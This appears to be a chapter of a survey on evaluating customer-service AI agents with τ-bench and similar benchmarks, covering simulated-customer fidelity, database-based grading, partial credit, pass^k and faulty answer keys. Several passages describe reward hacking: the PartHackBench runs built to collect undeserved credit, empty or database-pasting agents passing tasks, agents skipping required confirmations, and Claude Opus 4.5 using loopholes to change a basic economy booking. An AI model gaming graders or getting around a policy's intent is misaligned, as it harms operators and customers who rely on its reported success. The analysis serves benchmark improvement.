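It may be more useful to catch mistakes before the agent sees them. In *EgoBench*, one model drafts the customer's message, a second sends it back if it breaks a rule, and a third keeps a summary of progress. With one Qwen model, this raised the share of conversations without a failure from 89.4% to 97.7%. The second model applies the same four criteria as the final marking, which inflates the result. But a revision step also helped in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, where people did the marking. It raised the share of conversations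 in which the simulated user made no mistakes from 82.5% to 97.5%.

### What agents learn from an unfaithful customer

A simulated customer that departs from its brief distorts the agent's score in a benchmark, and in training it also affects how the agent later behaves. A common training method has the agent attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average.

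With this method, goal deviation mostly adds noise. If the customer forgets a constraint in three attempts out of eight, the agent may learn to avoid whatever it did in those three, even if it was right. Premature disclosure is a subtler problem. If the customer always gives its phone number unprompted, an attempt in which the agent would have asked for it scores no higher than one in which it wouldn't have, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to ask. Jain and Sandhu base this point on their count of missing tool calls and questions, although they did not train any agents.

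Choosing or training a simulated customer by the agent's success rate would make things worse because, as *ARGUS* points out, it rewards shortcuts such as revealing constraints early. The paper's training process scores each step of the customer's behavior separately and ignores whether the agent succeeded.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence that the choice of simulated user affects the trained agent. They trained copies of one small chat assistant that differed only in the simulated user, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a language model told to play a user learned to earn higher rewards from that simulated user, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a model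 fine-tuned on real users' messages was preferred 58% of the time. The effect could be smaller for customer-service agents, because this was open-ended chat without tools, and in a separate test on real-world tasks the two copies did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding, which tend to have right answers.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared tool-using agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user with agents trained with a much smaller model built for that role. Across eight environments, the agents trained with the smaller model did better with all nine simulated users that neither group had encountered in training. This shows that they were less dependent on the simulated user they trained with, but not that they would serve people better, since the tests included only simulated users.

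Making the customer say less doesn't automatically help. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced each sentence of a retail customer's replies with "inaudible" at a fixed rate, without the simulated customer knowing, and trained agents under both conditions. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Success with full replies | Success with 40% of sentences masked |
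|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| With full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| With 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% |

The agent trained on full replies lost 12.7 points when sentences were removed from the replies. Its talkative training partner is an unlikely cause, because the untrained model lost even more and training with masked replies gave no advantage when replies were masked. In booking tasks, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked turn, but this had almost no effect on success. Bao and colleagues got better results on those tasks by having the agent write down what it needed and what was missing, then comparing attempts that had reached the same point. The reward had to be specific enough to identify which question helped. Masking is harsher than progressive disclosure because the simulated customer responds as if it has already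 answered.

None of these experiments varied fidelity to the brief on its own. Jain and Sandhu propose training one agent with a high-scoring simulated customer and another with a low-scoring one, which would show how much fidelity matters. Until someone runs that experiment, the two main failures need different precautions. Goal deviation affected at most about 5% of their episodes, so a training team could discard the episodes where a judge finds it and lose little data. Premature disclosure is too common for that, so the judge's criteria would be better used to choose a simulated customer that rarely discloses information too early.

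## How the grader checks that the whole task was done

Whether or not the simulated customer followed its brief, the grader gives each episode a reward of 1 or 0. For the original τ-bench, Yao and colleagues define this reward as the product of two checks:

*r* = *r*ₐ × *r*ₒ

Here *r*ₐ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key leads to, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, *r*ₒ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact, and 0 otherwise. Failing either check makes the reward 0.

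The answer key for Mei Davis's task contains one database change and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64". The database change is the return of her water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The agent scores zero if it returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04, or if it gives both amounts but sends the refund to another payment method. The text check is a literal search, so "about $54" fails, but an agent that gave both figures and swapped them would pass.

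### Claims that the problem is fixed

The answer key lists the changes a correct agent would make, not the finished database. According to MASEval, a software library that reimplements τ²-bench, the grader rebuilds the starting situation twice. It replays the tool calls from the actual conversation in one copy and the key's actions in the other. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each database and compares the two. A difference in one field changes the hash, so an almost correct result fails.

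The agent's messages don't affect this comparison, because only tool calls change the database. If an agent tells Mei that it has processed her return but never calls the return tool, the replayed order still shows the bottle as delivered. The comparison also catches changes nobody asked for, such as returning the pet bed along with the bottle.

This protection is weaker when the correct outcome is to change nothing. Emma Kim wants to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not let the agent cancel. Her task file, printed in the EvalScope documentation, lists no actions and no facts to communicate, so an agent passes as long as it doesn't change the database. An agent that falsely told her it had cancelled the reservation would also pass. The file includes the line "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation", but that line doesn't count toward the reward.

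### Five kinds of check

Emma's file shows the more general scheme that Barres and colleagues introduced with τ²-bench. The scheme has five kinds of check, and each task specifies which ones count.

| Check | What it requires | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The final database matches the one the answer key leads to | Retail, airline and most banking tasks |
| Communication | The agent's messages contain the required facts | Retail and airline |
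| Status assertion | A function confirms a condition in the final state, such as the phone having service | Telecom |
| Action matching | The actions in the answer key appear in the episode | Telecom tasks that should end in a transfer, and the remaining banking tasks |
| Natural-language assertion | A statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | Listed for Emma Kim's task but not counted |

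According to the 2025 paper, telecom uses only status assertions. *Banking Data And Task Explorer* reports that the released code makes an exception for faults that nobody in the conversation can repair. For example, if the SIM card is locked with a PIN, the phone ends up in the same state whether the agent transfers the customer to a human or gives up, so the grader also checks for the transfer.

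MASEval notes that the original grader runs every check on every episode but combines only those that count toward the score. The grader also gives zero to any episode that ends prematurely, whatever state the database is in. The telecom run that ended on the agent's fifth error therefore scored zero even though all four settings were correct.

Some reimplementations grade differently. Inspect Evals describes a stricter rule for airline tasks: a language model must also judge that the agent met the natural-language goals. Under that rule, the agent that lied to Emma should fail. GPT-5 passed 58.0% of airline tasks in Inspect Evals and 62.5% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Its retail scores were 82.5% and 81.6%, respectively. The stricter rule could explain the lower airline score, but so could chance, since the standard error was about seven points.

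### How the telecom generator rules out partial fixes

Telecom tasks, unlike the handwritten retail and airline ones, come from a program that combines small subtasks. Each subtask is one fault, which Barres and colleagues define by three sets of functions:

| Functions | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Create the fault | Turn airplane mode on |
| Solution | Repair it, using tools that the agent or customer has | Toggle airplane mode |
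| Assertion | Test the final state | Check that the phone's service status is "connected" |

The initialisation and assertion functions can do things that neither the agent nor the customer can, such as setting a value directly. The solution functions are limited to actions that the agent or the customer can take, which guarantees that the two have the tools to make the repair.

The program puts alternative or mutually exclusive faults in the same group and picks at most one from each group. If the groups contain *n*₁, *n*₂, … , *n*_g faults, the number of possible combinations is

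(*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) × … × (*n*_g + 1) − 1

The "+ 1" in each bracket covers the option of choosing no fault from that group, and the "− 1" at the end removes the case where the phone has no faults. For example, three groups of one, two and three faults would give 2 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 23 combinations. Further rules discard some combinations. For instance, a mobile-data task must include at least one mobile-data fault.

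For each combination that can be repaired, the program then builds and tests a task. *Banking Data And Task Explorer* describes the steps in the released code:

1. Start with a working phone and account, and set the customer's name, number and location.
2. Run the initialisation functions and save the changes they make. These become the task's starting state.
3. Run the solution functions, which inspect the broken phone and return the tool calls that would fix it. Each call is marked as the agent's or the customer's.
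4. Open a fresh copy of the environment, confirm that everything works, apply the saved faults, replay the repairs, and confirm that every assertion holds.

This shows that the task has a solution and that the solution satisfies the grader. It doesn't show that every repair is needed. Barres and colleagues say they also verify that the task is "not resolved until all solution functions are applied". Write *s*₀ for the state after the faults go in, *sⱼ* for the state after the first *j* repairs, and *A*(*s*) = 1 if every assertion holds in state *s*. For a task with *m* repairs, the condition is

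*A*(*s*₀) = *A*(*s*₁) = … = *A*(*sₘ*₋₁) = 0, and *A*(*sₘ*) = 1

Suppose the last repair in a task is turning off Data Saver, a setting that slows the connection but doesn't cut it off. If the only assertion were that mobile data is on, the task would count as solved before that repair and fail this test. Requiring an "excellent" speed test result prevents this, since the phone can't reach that speed until Data Saver is off.

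The condition as written follows the repairs in only one order, so a task can pass verification even if the assertions don't test every repair. If turning off Data Saver came first in the list and the assertions didn't test speed, *A* would still be 0 until the last repair. The task would pass verification, and an agent could then pass the task without turning off Data Saver. Barres and colleagues don't say whether they tried other orders. The telecom assertions probably make such cases rare, because they test the result the customer wants, and most faults on the phone interfere with it.

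All 114 telecom tasks that Barres and colleagues selected for the benchmark combine at least two subtasks, so an agent that always stopped after its first successful repair should fail every repairable task in the set. Of the 114 tasks, 51 have two or three subtasks, and ten have eight or nine.

### Two faults out of three

Suppose a phone has three faults: airplane mode is on, mobile data is off and Data Saver is on. The customer wants an excellent speed test result. The table compares the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit that gives a third of a point for each repair.

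| Repairs so far | Speed test | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No connection | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane mode off | No connection | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mobile data also on | 55 Mbps, "Good" | 0 | 0.67 |
| Data Saver also off | 275 Mbps, "Excellent" | 1 | 1 |

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark from Apple in which an agent does tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. It uses a more elaborate form of partial credit, grading episodes by milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not.

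In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones. The agent must turn on the service and search for the contact, in either order, and then call the messaging tool. The message database must then contain the right phone number and roughly the right text. A program gives each milestone a similarity score from 0 to 1, depending on how well it matches some turn in the episode, and looks for the best overall match that keeps the required order. The final score is

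score = *N* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₘ*) / *m*

where *sᵢ* is the similarity for milestone *i*, and *N* is 0 if the episode touches a minefield and 1 otherwise. An agent that turned on the service, found the contact and then ran out of turns would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

The similarity scores can be fractions too. Lu and colleagues score a database record by taking the geometric mean of its fields' scores. If a message has the right phone number, which scores 1, and its text scores 0.64 for overlap with the expected text, the record scores √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. A wrong phone number scores 0, which makes the whole record score 0 regardless of the text.

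Minefields are mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one example, GPT-4 can't look up the current time, so it makes one up and uses it in a calculation, which sets its score to zero. But an agent that rarely calls tools rarely triggers a minefield. On these impossible tasks, a small Mistral model that often failed to use tools at all scored 76.8 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Lu and colleagues call the high scores of such weak models a side effect rather than a real strength.

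### The case for partial credit

Partial credit helps developers find out what went wrong. In one ToolSandbox run, GPT-4o spent most of its turns on the phone's settings and ran out of turns before finishing the task. An all-or-nothing reward would have given it zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. The milestones show that it got the settings right and obtained the user's location, so the developer would know to work on its efficiency.

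This matters more as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Without the partial-credit score, it would be hard to tell whether the agent was failing most tasks near the start or near the end.

All-or-nothing rewards can also cause a problem in training. A training method that compares several attempts at the same task learns nothing if they all score the same, and every attempt at a hard task may score zero. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that 38% of its training tasks would have had no variation in reward without partial credit. Its formula gives an unfinished attempt 0.3 times the share of required actions that the agent completed. An agent that made two of the three repairs on the phone would get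 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. This rewards progress but still leaves a large gap between a nearly finished task and a finished one.

### The case for all or nothing

A partial repair may not help the customer. After the first repair in the table, the agent has earned a third of a point, but the phone still has no connection. Someone also has to decide how much each step is worth. Equal thirds are easy to calculate, but they don't reflect what the customer gains from each repair.

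An average of partial scores also doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. GPT-4o averaged 73.0 out of 100 across ToolSandbox's scenarios, which doesn't mean it finished 73% of them. Some later researchers have added a cut-off to get a success rate. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a scenario as a success when its score exceeds 0.55. With one milestone per repair, an agent that fixed two of the phone's three faults would score 0.67 and count as successful, even though the phone still wouldn't get an excellent speed test result.

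Partial credit may also reward progress that no longer exists. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) had a language model design runs that would collect undeserved credit, for example by meeting a goal and then undoing it. They paired each with an honest run that ended with the same goals met. A scoring rule based on the most progress reached at any point gave the dishonest runs an average of 0.252 more than their honest counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers undid some of the progress in honest runs, this rule failed to detect the loss in all 14 cases. Two language-model judges detected it in 10 and 12 of the 14.

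A rule that counted only the goals met at the end gave the dishonest runs no extra credit and detected all 14 losses. This follows from how Yang and colleagues defined the rule and matched the runs, but it shows that partial credit doesn't have to reward temporary progress. A telecom grader could give credit for each fault that is fixed at the end. *OSWorld 2.0* already scores its checkpoints on the final state. ToolSandbox matches milestones to turns throughout the episode, so whoever writes a scenario has to specify that a change must last, though it can check that nothing in a given database has changed between two milestones.

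The experiment covered only 18 small tasks, and the dishonest runs came from a model told to look for loopholes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents would exploit loopholes without being told to. Such loopholes matter most in training, where an agent may find one by chance and be rewarded for using it.

Milestones are also laborious to write. Lu and colleagues had one expert write the scenarios and another test them, and they say the process takes many rounds of revision. The τ-bench grader compares final databases, so an agent can use any sequence of actions that produces the right one. Lu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they criticise τ-bench for requiring "a single predetermined sequence" of actions. Milestones can be more restrictive, because they can penalise an agent that completes the task without a required intermediate step.

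For customer service, the all-or-nothing reward is the better main score because it more closely reflects whether the customer got what they called for. Partial credit is more useful as a secondary score to guide developers. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both and sets the reward to zero for certain mandatory failures. Its results also show that rankings by partial credit can be fragile. On multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both language-model judges, but when the judge changed, Gemini overtook it in average partial credit by 0.005.

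### Passing every time

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, because both the agent and the simulated customer vary their wording. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k, from code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds.

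If an agent runs a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The first formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The fraction in the second gives the share that contain only failures.

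If an agent succeeds in three of four trials of a task, pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs of trials exclude the failure. But pass^4 is 0, because the only set of four trials includes the failure.

| *k* | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The formula with combinations is correct on average, whereas raising the success rate to the power *k* (0.75⁴ = 0.32 for four trials) overestimates the agent's reliability on average when there are only a few trials. However, the formula gives only a crude estimate for a single task. With four trials, pass^4 can only be 0 or 1 for each task, so it becomes informative only when averaged over many tasks.

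Which measure to use depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer can run tests on ten attempts and keep the one that works, so pass@k is reasonable for code. A customer whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled can't choose a better attempt. The two names are easy to confuse, and the EvalScope documentation gives its measure as pass@k in one place and "pass_hat_k" in another. At *k* = 4, the task above gets a perfect score under pass@k and zero under pass_hat_k.

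Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 6%. In the original retail tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of trials, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o therefore passed some tasks reliably and failed others some or all of the time.

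### The ceiling set by the customer's mistakes

The simulated customer's mistakes also lower pass^k, and more so as *k* grows. Suppose that critical user errors, which make a task impossible for the agent, occur in a fraction *e* of episodes, independently in each trial and at the same rate for every task. The agent can succeed in a trial only if the customer makes no critical error, which has probability 1 − *e*. It can succeed in all *k* trials only if this happens *k* times in a row, so

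pass^k ≤ (1 − *e*)^*k*

With the rates from the τ²-bench audit, 13% for airline and 6% for telecom, these would be the highest expected scores for a perfect agent:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 13% | 87% | 76% | 57% | 33% |
| *e* = 6% | 94% | 88% | 78% | 61% |

Someone who read an airline pass^4 of 57% as a measure of the agent alone could therefore mistake the customer's unreliability for the agent's.

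Assuming that errors are equally likely in every task gives the lowest possible ceiling for a given average error rate. Some briefs are much easier to get wrong than others. If the customer always made a critical error in 13% of the tasks and never in the rest, a perfect agent would score 87% for every *k*. The true ceiling for the airline tasks at *k* = 4 would therefore lie between 57% and 87%, and finding it would require auditing the same tasks repeatedly.

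The error rate also depends on the agent. On the benchmark's leaderboard, as quoted by Inspect Evals, GPT-5 passed 95.8% of telecom trials with GPT-4.1 as the customer. That is above the 94% ceiling and means that at most 4.2% of those trials had critical errors. The 6% figure comes from only three errors, so the difference may be chance. But the audit used a weaker agent, and every telecom error in the audit began when that agent offered to transfer the customer to a human. A stronger agent presumably makes that offer less often, so the customer has fewer chances to leave too early. With a 4.2% error rate, the ceiling for pass^4 would be about 84%.

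*τ-bench (airline, original)* lists faulty answer keys among the known problems affecting 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. If a key is simply wrong, a correct agent fails that task in every trial, so the fault lowers pass^1 and pass^8 by the same amount.

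## When strict grading gives the wrong verdict

A strict grader can still give a false pass, accepting an episode in which the agent did the job badly or not at all, or a false failure, rejecting one in which the agent did the job properly.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) estimates how often strict grading wrongly passes or fails an agent. Im ran agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini through 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench airline and retail tasks. Two annotators read 120 of the episodes and judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, without seeing the grader's verdict or the answer key. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, Im estimated that 7.0% of episodes were false passes and 11.2% were false failures. The grader passed a little over half of the episodes, so roughly one pass in eight and one failure in four were wrong.

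These errors partly cancel out, so although 18% of the individual verdicts were wrong, the agents' average success rate was only about four points too low. The annotators' labels are also uncertain, since Im was one of the two annotators and they agreed on 84% of episodes before discussing their differences. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, 18.5%, when experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench retail.

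### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench on an agent that returned only empty responses. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent that could read the policy and look up reservations passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The empty agent, which says nothing, does well because many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent should refuse these requests, which leaves the database unchanged. Saying nothing has the same effect, so comparing databases can't distinguish the two. Emma Kim's task has this weakness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database comparison as capturing whether the agent understood the task, but it can't do that when no change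 is expected.

Zhu and colleagues also found a smaller shortcut. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required answer appears word for word in the database, so an agent that pasted the whole database into a message would pass. An agent that used both shortcuts would pass 40% of the airline tasks.

The refusal tasks are still useful because agents that can act often fail them. In the part of Im's experiment without extra safeguards, the agent changed the database in 19.3% of airline episodes even though the answer key expected no change. Without these tasks, the benchmark couldn't test whether an agent can refuse a customer's request. But an agent that returns nothing never changes the database, so it would be better to keep the tasks and require the agent to tell the customer that it is refusing. It would also be better to publish the empty agent's score next to the others,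 so that readers know a 50% airline score is 12 points above the score for doing nothing.

Telecom largely avoids the problem because the phone is broken at the start, so an agent that does nothing fails the episode.

### The right result by improper means

Yao and colleagues call a reward of 1 necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent can skip the required confirmation and still pass. Such an agent will eventually book a flight that a user would have declined.

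Skipped steps like this are common in passing episodes. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues that found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of data-changing calls in the τ²-bench airline tasks, even though the final state was correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a program derived from the policy to count changes that an agent made without first looking up required information. For a standard agent, these made up 25.4% of the changes in passing airline episodes and 47.6% in passing retail episodes. The customer may have lost nothing in any of these cases. For example, an agent that cancels a trip without checking whether the plane has left does no harm if the plane is still at the gate, but it got the right result by luck.

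Im's results suggest that language models can't reliably catch such cases by reading the conversation. A GPT-4.1-mini judge passed 92.3% of the episodes that the database grader had failed. It also passed all 11 sampled episodes in which the annotators had confirmed a forbidden change, with or without the policy in its prompt. The strongest judge Im tried missed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct episodes.

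People also find it hard to judge whether the agent followed the policy. Im's annotators agreed on 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after meeting to settle their criteria.

### Answer keys that fail correct agents

Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found most of the known false failures in τ-bench while developing a safeguard that makes agents check with the user before changing anything. In *SABER*, they reviewed every airline and retail task and concluded that faulty answer keys capped scores at about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They listed corrections for 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks.

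Some of the answer keys were plainly wrong. One retail key included exchanging an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the key listed tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson when the customer wanted them for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Another key included a charge for two bags that should have been free.

Other keys accepted one reasonable outcome and rejected the rest. An agent that cancels a retail order has to record a reason, and in one task both "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" were acceptable. The key listed only "no longer needed", so an agent that recorded the other reason would leave the database in a different state and fail. In an airline task, the agent could reasonably add either three free checked bags to a booking or no bags, but the key allowed only adding no bags.

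Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs lacked necessary detail. In a typical example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file.

Several of the listed corrections only remove a calculation or a lookup from the answer key, and one lets the agent cancel two separate orders in either sequence. The grader compares final databases, so none of these corrections should change a verdict.

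At least one correction is doubtful. In one task, Raj Sanchez falsely claims that his cancellation was already approved, and the original answer key has the agent look up his reservation and leave it unchanged. Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation to the key, reasoning that he had approval by phone. An agent that refuses to take his word would pass the original task and fail the corrected one.

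Princeton University left the faulty tasks out instead of repairing them. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. It gives examples of what was wrong with the other 24:

- wrong keys, such as ones with the wrong passenger details
- keys that break the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the agent is not allowed to cancel
- ambiguous descriptions
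- requests that are impossible because they involve dates in the past

Sierra then corrected the benchmark. According to Sierra's repository, τ³-bench includes more than 75 task fixes, which remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, fix impossible constraints and add customer instructions for situations the old briefs didn't cover. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and other outside contributors, including Anthropic. Anthropic's own models are ranked on τ-bench, which is a reason to publish every change, as Sierra has done.

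### How far the corrections moved scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three agents on the original and corrected tasks, without their safeguard:

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

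GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones, where it beat one of the other models by 20 points. Someone choosing between these agents on the original scores would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.

Repairing the answer keys probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's gain. If faulty keys capped scores at 70%, repairing them could add at most about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained almost 34. Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote the briefs, which made the simulated customer's goals clearer and presumably made some tasks easier. With 50 tasks and three runs of each, chance could also explain a few points.

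Similarly, the best agent on Princeton University's results pages scored 58.8% on the full set, while the best on the cleaned set scored 83.1%. Each page lists 13 agents, and their average rises from about 44% to 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the excluded tasks. The gap between the best and worst agents also widens, from 37.5 points to 51, so the cleaned set separates them better despite having about half as many tasks. Some of the excluded tasks may have been hard as well as faulty, in which case part of the increase comes from an easier test.

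### When the policy itself has two readings

A key can also fail a competent agent when the policy doesn't settle what the agent should do. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the airline and retail policies clause by clause and found 17 such gaps. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. They affected none of the retail tasks, because the shop's software blocks the disputed actions however the agent reads the policy.

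Under one disputed clause, if a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel, the agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original answer keys for two tasks included a certificate but no change to the booking. Cuadron and colleagues called this an error, and Sierra later removed the certificates. Cao thinks the wording supports either reading.

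In one run, GPT-5 followed the strict interpretation and changed the customer's flights before issuing a $150 certificate, the amount in the answer key. It scored zero because the key didn't include the flight change.

The affected tasks make agents look inconsistent as well as weak, and this inconsistency lowers pass^k. When Cao ran three agents four times on every task, the results for the same agent and task varied 1.62 times as much on these seven tasks as on the rest.

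### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes the best-known disputed failure. In a τ²-bench airline task, a distressed customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The policy forbids such changes, and the benchmark expects a refusal. But the policy also lets every customer change cabin, and lets customers in higher cabins change flights, so Claude upgraded the booking and then changed the flights, which the grader marked as a failure.

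Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". It added that in other contexts, finding a clever way around an intended restriction could count as reward hacking, or satisfying the letter of a rule or objective in a way its designers didn't want.

The model's system card, Anthropic's longer technical report, describes the upgrade less favorably, as one of two "loopholes" the model used. The blogger thezvi quotes this description in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The other loophole was to cancel a booking and make a new one, without counting this as a modification. According to the system card, the model seemed to act out of empathy for customers in difficulty. It stopped using the loopholes when the policy included an explicit statement that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route.

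There is a good case for calling the upgrade valid. The policy allows each step, the airline collects the higher fare, and the customer gets the flexibility that every economy passenger pays for.

The argument for calling it an evasion is that the airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply because the customer can't change it. If an upgrade removes the restriction, the rule stops only customers whose agent doesn't find this workaround. The clause on cabin changes also seems to let the customer move back down afterwards, which would leave them with a basic economy ticket that had been changed despite the rule.

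The benchmark's own keys are inconsistent on this. Cao describes Task 45, which is very similar to Anthropic's task, but its key requires the agent to refuse. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each found the upgrade route in one of four runs, and that run was graded a failure. In Task 32, however, the key requires the agent to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights.

Task 7 is even more confusing because the sources disagree about the correct answer. *Soteria* (2026) reports that the grader gave full credit to an agent that upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, a workaround the paper considers a policy violation. Cuadron and colleagues' corrected key requires the same upgrade. Cao thinks the original key breaks the policy.

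Given these contradictions, Claude's score of zero is little evidence about its competence. The score may still be useful to an airline that wants its agents to refuse, because it shows that the written policy isn't clear enough about refusing. The model's response to clearer wording suggests that it was interpreting the rule rather than ignoring it.

Sierra dealt with the contradiction by changing the simulated customers' instructions. Cao compared the files for the two versions and found that τ³-bench altered 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with policy gaps, but left the airline and retail policies unchanged. The customer in Task 32 now asks for the upgrade and the flight change as separate steps. The customer in Task 45 is told, "Under NO circumstances will you upgrade your cabin".

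This gives each task one correct outcome but makes the simulation somewhat less realistic. A traveller with a family emergency would probably want to know the price before ruling out an upgrade. The next task about a basic economy ticket will also run into the same gap in the policy. Cao proposes adding a sentence to the policy that forbids agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it. That would give both tasks one correct outcome and let the customer in Task 45 behave more naturally.

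### Faulty tasks near the ceiling

When Sierra released τ³-bench, it reported that text agents with reasoning scored about 85% in its comparison with voice agents. GPT-5.5 has since come close to a perfect telecom score with some simulated customers. Scores in the banking domain were much lower at its release. The best agent, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, passed about 25% of the tasks, and the pass rate was only 40% even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed.

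A faulty task does more damage to a score of 90% than to one of 25%. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the tasks have keys that no correct agent can match, and that an agent passes a fraction *p* of the sound tasks. The share of its failures that come from faulty keys is then

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

With *f* at 8%, which is what Cuadron and colleagues' ceiling of 92% implies for the original retail tasks, the results are:

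| Sound tasks passed | Benchmark score | Failures caused by faulty keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 15% |
| 80% | 74% | 30% |
| 95% | 87% | 63% |
| 99% | 91% | 90% |

A developer whose agent scores 46% can mostly trust that a failure is the agent's fault. At 91%, however, errors in the benchmark cause nine in ten failures. A developer who tries to fix those failures will teach the agent to repeat errors in the answer key, such as exchanging an item for itself in the retail example.

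Faulty tasks also shrink the measured differences between agents, because a weak agent would have failed many of them anyway. When Cao removed the seven airline tasks with policy gaps, GPT-5's score rose by 4.5 points, while the two weaker agents gained less than one point each. GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking grew from 12.5 points to 16.2.

False failures are easier to find when an agent scores high, because there are fewer failures to read. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts spent about 11 minutes on each task. At that rate, reading every failure of an agent that passes 90% of the 375 τ³-bench tasks would take about seven hours. Checking its passes for skipped confirmations and silent refusals would take about 60 hours.

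## Comparing simulated users with real people

Even if the simulated customer follows its brief and the answer key is correct, we can't tell from the score how the agent would do with real people. The direct way to find out is to replace the simulated customer with real people and keep the tasks, agent and grader the same. Zhou and colleagues did this for all of the original τ-bench, and Seshadri and colleagues did it for a small set of retail tasks with a more varied group of people.

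### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants saw a τ-bench brief beside a chat window, typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, and then answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

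The same agent then served 31 simulated customers on the same tasks. Eighteen were proprietary models, nine were open, and four were models that their developers had trained to imitate users or sound human.

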